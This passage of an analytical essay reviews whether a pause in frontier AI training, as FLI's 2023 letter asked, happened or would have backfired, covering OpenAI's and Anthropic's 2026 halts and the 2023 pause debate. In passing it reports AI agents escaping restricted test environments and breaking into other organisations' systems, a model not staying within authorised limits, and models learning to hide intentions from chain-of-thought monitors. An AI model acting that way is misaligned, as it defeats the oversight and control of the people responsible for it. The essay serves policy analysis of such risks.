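The flat stretch may also be partly a measurement error. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, which makes scores from before and after the change hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the chart is an artefact, and OpenAI admits its test set is small. A year without a successor was also not unusual, since almost three years had separated GPT-3 from GPT-4. Nobody used the year to write the shared safety protocols FLI had wanted.

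### Promises to stop under stated conditions

From late 2023, companies made a weaker commitment than a pause. They would keep training, but promised to stop or to withhold a model if it became too dangerous for their existing safeguards.

Anthropic published the first such promise, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, as FLI's six months were running out. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), based on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) explains that an ASL-2 model can give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably, and in no more detail than an internet search would. An ASL-3 model could give real help to somebody with basic technical knowledge. Anthropic had to protect an ASL-3 model's code better and block its dangerous answers. If it could not do that at once, it had to weaken the model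 or postpone its release. The first version of the policy also committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more powerful models if it fell behind on its own safety procedures.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. In that version, OpenAI graded the risks of each model and would stop developing any model that still graded "critical", the highest level, with safeguards in place. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company set for itself.

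Infobae, drawing on Bloomberg, describes one occasion when Anthropic had to act on its policy. In February 2025, members of its safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were releasing models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team decided that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful. The policy worked as written, but it delayed an already trained model by only days, far less than FLI had imagined.

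In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition is reasonable from the company's side, because a company loses less by stopping alone when it is well ahead. It is also hard to meet. Amodei wrote in November of that year that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

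Four months after the rewrite, Anthropic said it would slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay on Anthropic's stock-market listing, argues that this pledge "never has to be kept" because at least one rival will always refuse.

### OpenAI's halts, August and September 2026

During 2026, AI agents being tested or trained repeatedly escaped their restricted environments, and some broke into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents led OpenAI and Anthropic to stop some of their work.

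In its first announcement, on 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, would reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework (Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*). A model at this level can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system from a general instruction. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. Altman wrote that the company needed a little longer to release the model safely, "but hopefully not too long".

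OpenAI also disclosed, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August, that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale.

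OpenAI had already ended its two-week stop and resumed training under tighter controls when the public heard of it, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, pointed out that the stop must have begun at least two weeks before the announcement, by about 4 August. The hold on the largest run was public while it lasted, but OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. AFP described the held run as the one that would produce Astra, but OpenAI was already testing Astra by then, so AFP probably conflated two separate things.

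OpenAI also stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and reviewed each workload before restarting it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company said that the stricter standards had caused significant costs and delays. The new monitoring alone takes extra compute equal to about 20% of what the monitored activity uses. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quoted Altman as saying that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI thus slowed down alone, which many people in 2023 had assumed no leading company would do, though it did so only for weeks and after its own agents had caused an embarrassing incident.

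OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the critical level. According to AFP, it began releasing the model to selected customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first pause. The company had responded to the critical rating with stronger safeguards and a short delay.

OpenAI's widest halt came later that month. By 25 September, it had said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. "Inference" means running a finished model, and "tool-use" covers actions such as executing code or browsing the web. The press reported this as a pause in training the company's latest models. The pause may have been narrower, because pretraining involves no tools and OpenAI could have continued it. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press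 linked it to others over the summer. OpenAI gave no date for resuming and said it would first need to be confident in additional safeguards.

A few days later, on 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' summary of the story, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI's decision was about a finished or nearly finished product, whereas FLI had asked for a stop to training and said little about releases.

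### Anthropic's halts, August 2026 to January 2027

Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations of its models and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Anthropic's larger step was to delay pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", as Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better,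 according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Anthropic's third measure was the 14-day wait before it uses a new model to develop the next one. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". If the leading company is three months ahead, six weeks is half its lead. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had reported a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. If that rate held, then even if the delay had stopped all progress for six weeks, which it did not, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks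 at the earlier speed.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic delayed anything. Nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or will see pretraining begin, as Tech Trenches objected. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered if Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would expose a fake pause. A third thought the delay was credible because Anthropic had also moved many researchers from improving capabilities to safety, which is expensive.

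Better evidence comes from the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. In it, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches, which found the passage among the risk factors, accepts that some delay probably happened, since a false statement there could bring lawsuits. The passage also shows that the decision was at least five weeks old when the essay announced it. Investors did not treat the delay as a serious setback. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, although an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

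### The halts against FLI's conditions

The table compares each halt with FLI's four conditions. It leaves out the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's hold on new releases because neither stopped training.

| Halt | How long | Six months? | Public? | Verifiable? | All key actors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra work below its new security standard, from 7 August | Weeks; varied by workload | No | Yes | No | No |
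| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for deployment | Two weeks | No | Only afterwards | No | No |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement-learning run | At least ten days, to 28 August | No | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement-learning environments and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks | No | Disclosed 31 August | No | No |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and inference with tools, September | No end date given | No; under 11 weeks by early December | Yes | No | No |
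| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | No | Yes, from 30 November; earlier in the prospectus | No | No |

No halt met FLI's conditions on length, verification or including the other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic most often met the condition of making a halt public, which was also the easiest to meet. FLI wanted companies to stop training everything more powerful than GPT-4, which by 2026 included every frontier model in use, and none of the halts was nearly that broad.

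Verification has made a little progress. Both companies agreed in September to let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, and Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun doing this. Such evaluators could in principle confirm that a training run has not started. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company was giving evaluators the full access it had promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

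The other developers did not pause when OpenAI did, and OpenAI had not made its halts conditional on their stopping. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, in the same week as OpenAI's widest halt, and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents.

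### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei has tried to turn these separate decisions into a common policy, which he calls pacing. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the improvement of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Companies would take enough time over each model to align and protect it, and outsiders would check that they had, but pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He said he had been persuaded by the summer's incidents and by the speed at which AI had begun to help build its own successors since about then.

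Amodei's plan had three parts. Every frontier company would accept embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on unchecked progress, with government help where competition law or other rules stood in the way. Democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. Amodei did not insist on this order.

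He also judged that slowing AI down in 2023 "made little sense", because nobody could have used the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently as agents, or deceive or hack to any significant degree. He compared studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But current models offer an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong, so he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

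This is a good argument about laboratory research and probably the best case against the letter's timing, but it leaves out the other half of what FLI wanted to use the pause for. Governments can set up regulators, auditors, liability rules and a system for tracking compute without a dangerous model to practise on, and doing so takes years. Amodei's 2026 proposals include independent audits and mandatory testing, which FLI had asked for in 2023. If governments had begun then, some of what he proposed would already have been in place.

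In the November essay, Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Mowshowitz found this unsatisfying. He pointed out that the first reason applies to a pause by America or Anthropic alone, but not to one that China joins. He wanted Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part and, if not, to say that the other two reasons are enough by themselves. He also saw no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why it would notice in time if it could not. Both criticisms seem fair. The essay gives more support for the claim that a pause is infeasible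 than for the separate claim that it is undesirable.

Amodei went on to propose five elements for an American law:

- risk assessments for commercial models
- mandatory testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involved
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

For the speed limit, he wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next. A qualified agency could extend the wait. He likened this to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. Pacing would include "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He calls a pause undesirable, but he is asking for a law that would let a government stop a training run. He objects to a general pause of fixed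 length, but accepts stopping a particular model that has failed a test.

The other leading companies quickly supported the September essay. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman agreed and promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI, while Musk endorsed the essay but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would fall well short of the training pause Musk had called for three years earlier.

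Critics mostly asked who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worried about outside regulation instead. According to Freedom Bunker, he thought Amodei had neglected the question of who controls the regulators, and that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow would shut everybody else out.

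### Pachocki's threshold

Pachocki's post of 22 November is the closest any leading laboratory has come to proposing a line that all developers would agree not to cross. He suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would respect until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a "concrete milestone". His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. OpenAI's research in 2025 had found that a model that detects it is being monitored can learn to hide its intentions from this method.

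Pachocki chose perplexity because models have gained new abilities as the score fell, and nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Models below 0.8 developed what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and they began producing answers one after another after it moved to a model at about 0.76, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects further jumps between 0.68 and 0.7, but he does not know what they will be and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He thinks AI research could itself produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than work on monitoring could keep up.

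In 2023 FLI could not say where "more powerful than GPT-4" began. A limit on perplexity would at least set a specific number, but Pachocki listed several serious weaknesses: developers use different test texts and training data, the score does not translate directly into ability at particular tasks, and nobody knows how low it can go. Reasoning at length also makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so an industry agreement in 2023 that only set a limit near GPT-4's score of 0.91 might have stopped very little of what OpenAI released up to GPT-5.2.

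According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind said a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's head of AI said different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. Mowshowitz thought the score was worth tracking but left out at least half of what matters.

Bloomberg noted in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, published in The Straits Times, that Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a starting date. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and eight days later he and Greg Brockman proposed their own limits. The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to Pachocki's proposal.

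### Governments

FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium if AI labs did not pause, but none has. Italy took the first official action against an AI product after the letter, when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. The block was over privacy and did not restrict training, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later. The European Union set a threshold closer to FLI's. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk". Developers of such models have to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need permission to train.

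The American and Chinese governments rejected the slowdown that Amodei called for in September 2026. President Trump argued that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese reading had some basis, since Amodei wanted Washington to keep its controls on exports to China while negotiating with Beijing about safety.

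Later that month the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China, and on 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, and some lawmakers want a dedicated Senate committee on AI. Trump still opposes broad restrictions. The new members take their seats in January 2027, when Anthropic is due to decide whether to start pretraining.

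## Would a pause have backfired?

Nobody can say for certain whether a pause would have backfired, because the pause FLI wanted never took place. Most predictions about its effects rested on assumptions about conditions in 2023, such as how far China trailed the United States or how fast computing power was growing. Later events provide evidence about several of those assumptions, but they cannot settle the predictions.

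### The AI Pause Debate

The most thorough debate about a pause's effects took place in September 2023, as FLI's six months were running out. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism invited a group of writers to hold it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the debate a few weeks later in *Pause For Thought* (2023). He wrote that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but that they disagreed about whether a pause would make things better or worse.

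According to Alexander, the organisers could not find one person to defend FLI's request as written. He sorted the positions people did hold into types:

- **Simple pause.** Companies stop for six months or some other fixed time. This was FLI's headline request.
- **Surgical pause.** The leading developers wait until dangerous AI is close, then stop for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allows.
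- **Regulatory pause.** Companies stop until governments have set up an agency that can judge new models.
- **Total stop.** Governments halt frontier development everywhere, perhaps for decades.
- **No pause.**

FLI's letter combined the first type with parts of the third, since it called for a six-month pause as well as new regulators and safety protocols. In much of the debate, people were learning that an objection to one type may not apply to another.

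Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the AI nonprofit EleutherAI, made the fullest case against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023). She argued that governments would probably fail to make a pause global, and that a partial one would move the work to less careful places. If governments did succeed, she thought, the power needed to enforce the pause could lead to permanent tyranny. She also expected a pause to hold back safety research and to end in a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Her post drew 167 comments, the most of any listed in the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*.

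### A pause that some countries ignore

Belrose argued that any country could gain a huge economic and military advantage by refusing to sign a treaty, or by signing it and continuing development in secret. Some might hold back if they believed that advanced AI would be very hard to control, but she doubted that anyone could persuade all of them of this, especially within three to ten years. The treaty against chemical weapons did not reassure her, because she thought AGI would be much more useful to an army than poison gas.

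She therefore asked what would happen if only the United States and some of its allies paused. Illegal laboratories inside those countries could train models on computers abroad. The researchers who cared least about safety could join foreign companies without leaving home, and governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead while they could. Companies that obeyed the law would look for loopholes, such as building a model with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that used them more efficiently. The two groups of countries would grow hostile to each other, and the ones that had paused might be tempted to go to war before the others got too far ahead.

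David Manheim, a policy researcher who also took part in the debate, called this a "giant straw man". He wanted governments to start monitoring large AI systems at once, enforce existing laws, and commit to an international body that would review anything larger than GPT-4, rather than have a few countries stop for a while. He agreed with Belrose that a halt by a single company or country would favour the least responsible developers. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stopgap did not guarantee that a global agreement would follow, and asked whether the pause would be worse than nothing if none did. Any plan that starts with some countries has to answer that question, and Manheim mostly answered it by arguing that agreements are easier to reach than she thought.

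The two sides then argued over precedents. Gerald Monroe, a commenter, offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a very powerful and profitable or military technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim named CFCs, the industrial gases that damaged the ozone layer, and human cloning, though he admitted neither was an exact match. He also pointed to the nuclear treaties, which had limited arsenals and kept most countries from getting the bomb. Monroe answered that the great powers had accepted limits only after building enough warheads to destroy each other. Manheim later wrote, in a passage Alexander quotes, that Monroe had convinced him a full moratorium was harder to get than he had argued.

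Events so far support Belrose's doubts about a global pause. No government has imposed a moratorium, and in 2026 Washington and Beijing both rejected even a slowdown. Her prediction about loopholes also looks good in hindsight, since a legal limit on the size of pretraining runs would have missed much of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. But her central claim, that a partial pause would drive work abroad and underground, remains untested because no country has paused.

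### Would China have gained?

Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who had chaired a US government commission on AI and national security, made the best-known version of the argument that a pause would help rivals. He told the Australian Financial Review in April 2023 that he opposed a six-month pause because it would "simply benefit China".

Alexander explained the reasoning behind such claims. If America stops for six months and China does not, China gains six months on America. The same applies between companies, since those that care most about safety are the most likely to comply. Unless somebody enforces the pause on everyone, the careful developers lose their lead for no benefit.

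But a lead also lets a country pause without falling behind. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind. The West could then stop for almost two years, use the time for safety research, and still finish first. Whether Schmidt was right therefore depends on how large the American lead was and how much of it a six-month pause would have used up. FLI had said six months was not long enough for others to catch up.

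Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023. By that figure, a six-month American pause that China ignored would have erased nearly all of that lead if Chinese developers had kept their pace. They might have slowed down without American developers showing what works and publishing some of their methods. Or they might have sped up, as Belrose expected, if Beijing had seen an opening. Both effects are hard to estimate.

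What happened without a pause does not settle whether one would have backfired. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 compared the best American and Chinese models on a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. The American lead fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. American companies had not paused, so a pause cannot have caused the narrowing, which therefore does not prove Schmidt right about China. The narrowing does weaken one inference people drew from his warning, that the way to keep a lead was to refuse to slow down. It is also consistent with the view that a pause would have narrowed the gap faster.

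Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy, which was drafting American legislation, supported a pause. He argued that the United States could regulate its own companies first and use export controls to hold back countries without adequate rules, because Western countries and their allies control most of the supply chain for advanced chips. Alexander thought such controls would slow China only a little, and only until its own chips were good enough.

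Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did not think the future looked any brighter if the most responsible organisation built AGI first (*Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, 2023). He argued that a careful company might avoid destroying the world with its own system but would still not know how to use it safely against everyone else's. If he was right, there was little reason to worry about losing a lead. Most people who made the China argument disagreed because they expected the winner to be able to control what it had built.

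The halts of 2026 are the closest evidence of how rivals would respond to a pause, but they are weak evidence. Anthropic released a new model in the week of OpenAI's widest halt, and Google released several that autumn, as the racing argument predicts. But these companies had almost certainly trained the models before OpenAI stopped, so the releases do not show that anyone sped up to take advantage. Anthropic also later delayed its own next pretraining run, which a company trying to exploit a rival's halt would be unlikely to do. All the halts were short, and OpenAI kept much of its work going, so they cannot show what would happen if a leading company stopped all frontier training for six months.

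### Hardware overhang

Many critics thought hardware overhang would make a pause do more harm than good, because the first training run afterwards could suddenly use all the computing power that had built up unused during the pause.

The basic sum is short. If the compute behind the largest training run grows by a factor g each year, a pause of t years allows a jump of

g^t.

If the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, roughly the rate Epoch AI has estimated, a six-month pause would be followed by a jump of 5^0.5, or about 2.2 times. Algorithms also improve, so the same compute produces a better model. If they improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year, and the jump would be 15^0.5, or about 3.9 times.

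| Length of pause | Better chips only | Compute up fivefold a year | Algorithms up threefold as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.15 times | 2.2 times | 3.9 times |
| One year | 1.3 times | 5 times | 15 times |
| Two years | 1.7 times | 25 times | 225 times |

The column for better chips uses Belrose's figure, a doubling of computing power per dollar every two and a half years. She worked out that this would give at least 16 times after ten years and 256 times after twenty. Her numbers grow much more slowly than the others because most of the fivefold growth comes from companies spending more money, on larger clusters and longer runs. The larger jumps in the table therefore rest on four assumptions:

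- Companies keep buying chips at the old rate, although they cannot yet train larger models on them.
- Researchers keep improving algorithms without being able to try them at full scale. Alexander thought that a pause would slow this work only slightly.
- The pause ends for everyone on the same day, with no limit raised in stages.
- Without the pause, companies would have trained larger models in those months.

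The last assumption conflicts with another popular objection. Alexander reported that most people thought companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, and that a six-month pause would therefore change nothing. In that case it would not cause a dangerous leap either, so the two objections can't both apply to the same company. Going by Altman's statements, a pause might have been nearly pointless for OpenAI, but Google was training Gemini and would have had to stop.

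The first assumption depends on how long companies expect to wait. One commenter under Bensinger's post argued that companies sure of resuming in six months would keep building data centres and collecting data, but would spend less on both if they first had to satisfy a new regulator that might refuse them, because the money could be wasted. By this reasoning, a short pause with a firm end date would lead to more stockpiling per month than an open-ended one. Larsen argued that progress also attracts money. OpenAI could raise funds more easily after GPT-4 because the model was good, so a company that had released nothing new would have less to spend, and AI might not fully return to its old path.

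Larsen thought that a six-month pause would mostly delay training runs already scheduled, and that a year-long pause would slow AI a little and then cause a significant leap. He favoured preparing for a much longer pause, lasting until safety measures were ready, but did not call for one immediately. He saw little use in any pause that ended with a return to business as usual.

Critics who agree about the size of the jump still have to show that it would do harm. Belrose argued that developers make AI safe by trial and error, fixing each generation's mistakes and using well-tested models to help check the next, and that a sudden jump leaves less time for this. She thought almost all the risk of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals came from such jumps, which people in the field call a fast takeoff.

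A factor of 2.2 is small, however, compared with the more than sixtyfold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The first models after a six-month pause would have been about as large a step up in compute as Gemini Ultra, which Google trained in 2023 without any pause. The objection is much stronger against a pause of two years or more, because growth in compute alone would approach the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A government could make the jump less sudden by raising the permitted size gradually. Belrose agreed that this would help, but doubted that politicians would manage a careful schedule and thought that the hardware available for training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause.

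Bensinger argued that the jump would not matter if superhuman AI was very close. With only three years left, he thought, nobody would learn to control it in time, whether progress was smooth or sudden. A two-year pause that delayed AI by only six months would at least give governments six more months to step in. The commenter replied that this makes sense only for someone almost certain of disaster. Someone who gave humanity a 50% chance of avoiding disaster with three uninterrupted years, and 10% with a two-year pause followed by 18 hurried months, would be right to refuse the pause, they said. The commenter made up these numbers for illustration, but the two did disagree about the odds, since Bensinger thought the chance was close to zero either way.

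The training halts of 2026 were too short to test any of this. At the growth rates above, OpenAI's two weeks without reinforcement learning on its deployment models would produce a jump of 6% to 11%, and Anthropic's six-week delay would produce a jump of 20% to 37%. Ordinary differences between successive models would hide effects of that size. Both companies also continued other work on their models during these periods.

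### Would safety research have stalled?

Belrose thought a pause would hurt the safety research it was supposed to help. Researchers could test their ideas only on models no more capable than GPT-4, which she thought developers could "already align pretty well", so the researchers would have little left to learn from them.

As evidence, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers who worried about advanced AI had no general-purpose system to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued on internet forums and ran small experiments. She considered that period in effect the last pause, and thought its results were poor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the leading groups of the time, had since admitted that its main efforts had failed. She expected another pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become entrenched because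 nobody could test them.

In the comments, Daniel Filan objected that she was too hard on the early theorists, some of whose ideas had held up. Others, including Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes, said that teaching a chatbot to behave politely might only teach it to say nice things to the people in charge of it while it kept other goals. On that view, GPT-4's good behaviour was not a sign that safety research was going well.

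Later evidence supports one half of Belrose's argument and counts against the other. In an essay of September 2026, Amodei compared the 2023 models to bacteria, which is close to her point that researchers need capable systems to study. The most worrying behaviour, such as agents escaping from test environments, appeared in models far stronger than GPT-4. But she had also written that it was hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned, and that existing methods showed promise for very powerful models. The incidents of 2026 do not suggest that alignment has kept pace with capabilities. OpenAI's finding that a model can learn to hide its intentions from a monitor also counts against her claim that training would almost surely eliminate secret plans.

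Her objection matters less than it seems to for a pause of only six months. Rivals did not clearly match GPT-4 until early 2024, so safety researchers outside the laboratories had almost nothing stronger than GPT-4 to study during those months. The people who lost out would have been those inside Google and other companies with unreleased models.

A surgical pause is meant to address this difficulty by waiting until the models are worth studying. Alexander thought the best time for a six-month pause would be just before dangerous AI, and that a leading company could pause then without anyone else's agreement. He admitted that nobody might recognise the moment. One commenter on Bensinger's post thought the right moment was more likely to have been "a year ago" than still to come. Anthropic's delay in the winter of 2026 is a modest version of this kind of pause, although it is shorter than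 Alexander's example and began when Amodei already thought the risks were serious.

### Enforcement and tyranny

Belrose thought that even a global pause could end badly. She argued that keeping every country from building advanced AI would require an authority so powerful that it might become a permanent dictatorship, which she considered about as bad as extinction. In the comments, she estimated a roughly 30% to 40% chance of tyranny if efforts to enforce a pause worked, compared with a 1% to 2% risk of catastrophe from a technical failure to align AI.

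On those numbers, a perfect pause could remove at most two percentage points of danger and would add at least thirty. Even Alexander's much higher estimate of the chance that AI destroys the world, about 20%, is less than 30%. Anyone who accepts a figure like his has to reject Belrose's estimate of the risk of tyranny to favour a global pause.

Alexander called the worry that a pause would lead to a world government "silly". He thought treaties fail because governments don't sign them or don't keep them, as with the agreements on global warming. He also thought many ordinary people disliked AI enough to support a ban, but would turn against the ban once it interfered with their laptops. Manheim also argued against the worry, pointing out that decades of controls on nuclear weapons had not produced a world government.

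Both replies are more convincing for a short pause than for a long one. Mowshowitz counted at most four organisations able to train anything beyond GPT-4 in 2023, and a government can find four companies without spying on everybody. As training gets cheaper, there are more organisations to monitor. By June 2025 Epoch AI knew of more than 30 models above GPT-4's approximate scale, which supports Belrose's prediction that a pause would become harder to enforce over time.

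Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that falling computing prices would undermine a long pause. The price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, about a decade of progress would cancel out the increase. Algorithms were improving even faster, often through small experiments and published papers, so stopping that progress would mean policing what researchers write as well as what they buy. Barnett concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require something like a global police state, though he said he was uncertain. Alexander agreed that a stop could not last indefinitely by ordinary means. He guessed that drastic limits on computing might postpone superhuman AI from about 2040 to 2070 at the latest.

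Nobody can yet tell whether the forecast of tyranny was right, because the world has never tried to enforce even a weak version of the pause. Evidence that training is getting cheaper supports only the premise that enforcement gets harder. It is equally consistent with Alexander's expectation that governments would give up.

### A pause that does not end

Barnett's main worry was that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone planning it. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that laws with no fixed end would delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with leaving it alone. This estimate was not specifically about FLI's six-month pause, and he said a brief pause might even do some good.

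Barnett pointed to past halts that ended quickly and others that lasted. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 halt on recombinant DNA experiments. But the halt to above-ground nuclear tests that began in 1958 led to a treaty in 1963, and bans on cloning people and editing the human germline have lasted with no end in sight. FLI had cited recombinant DNA, cloning and the germline as proof that society can hold back. Barnett thought they showed that nobody can tell in advance whether a halt will be short or lasting. His example of a short pause growing longer was Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear power for three months after the 2011 Fukushima accident and later abandoned nuclear power.

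He saw two reasons why AI might go the same way. First, regulators might ask companies to prove that a system was safe, and he doubted that anyone could do so in six months, or perhaps in decades, because a system might hide its intentions. FLI's standard of safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" would have the same problem. Second, the hardware overhang would make the jump larger with every extra year of waiting. Politicians might therefore be afraid to end the pause and keep extending it.

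Manheim was not convinced that governments would keep a policy that everyone agreed had become irrelevant, but Barnett persuaded him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. Alexander was torn. He doubted that a pause could become permanent without a police state, but noted that California had made building houses nearly impossible without one. He also feared a future without AI more than most participants did. In that future, he thought, humanity would more likely than not be dead or in steep decline within a hundred years, mainly from engineered diseases or failing institutions. He still thought short, well-aimed pauses were worthwhile.

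The pauses since 2023 are only weak evidence about whether a six-month pause would have been hard to end. Italy's block on ChatGPT and OpenAI's hold on its largest reinforcement learning run both ended within weeks. OpenAI's wider halt and Anthropic's delay could last longer, but both companies have a strong incentive to resume because they make their money from new models. A legal moratorium would be different, because people who feared for their jobs or simply disliked AI would have a reason to defend it after its original purpose had gone.

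## Did the letter itself do harm?

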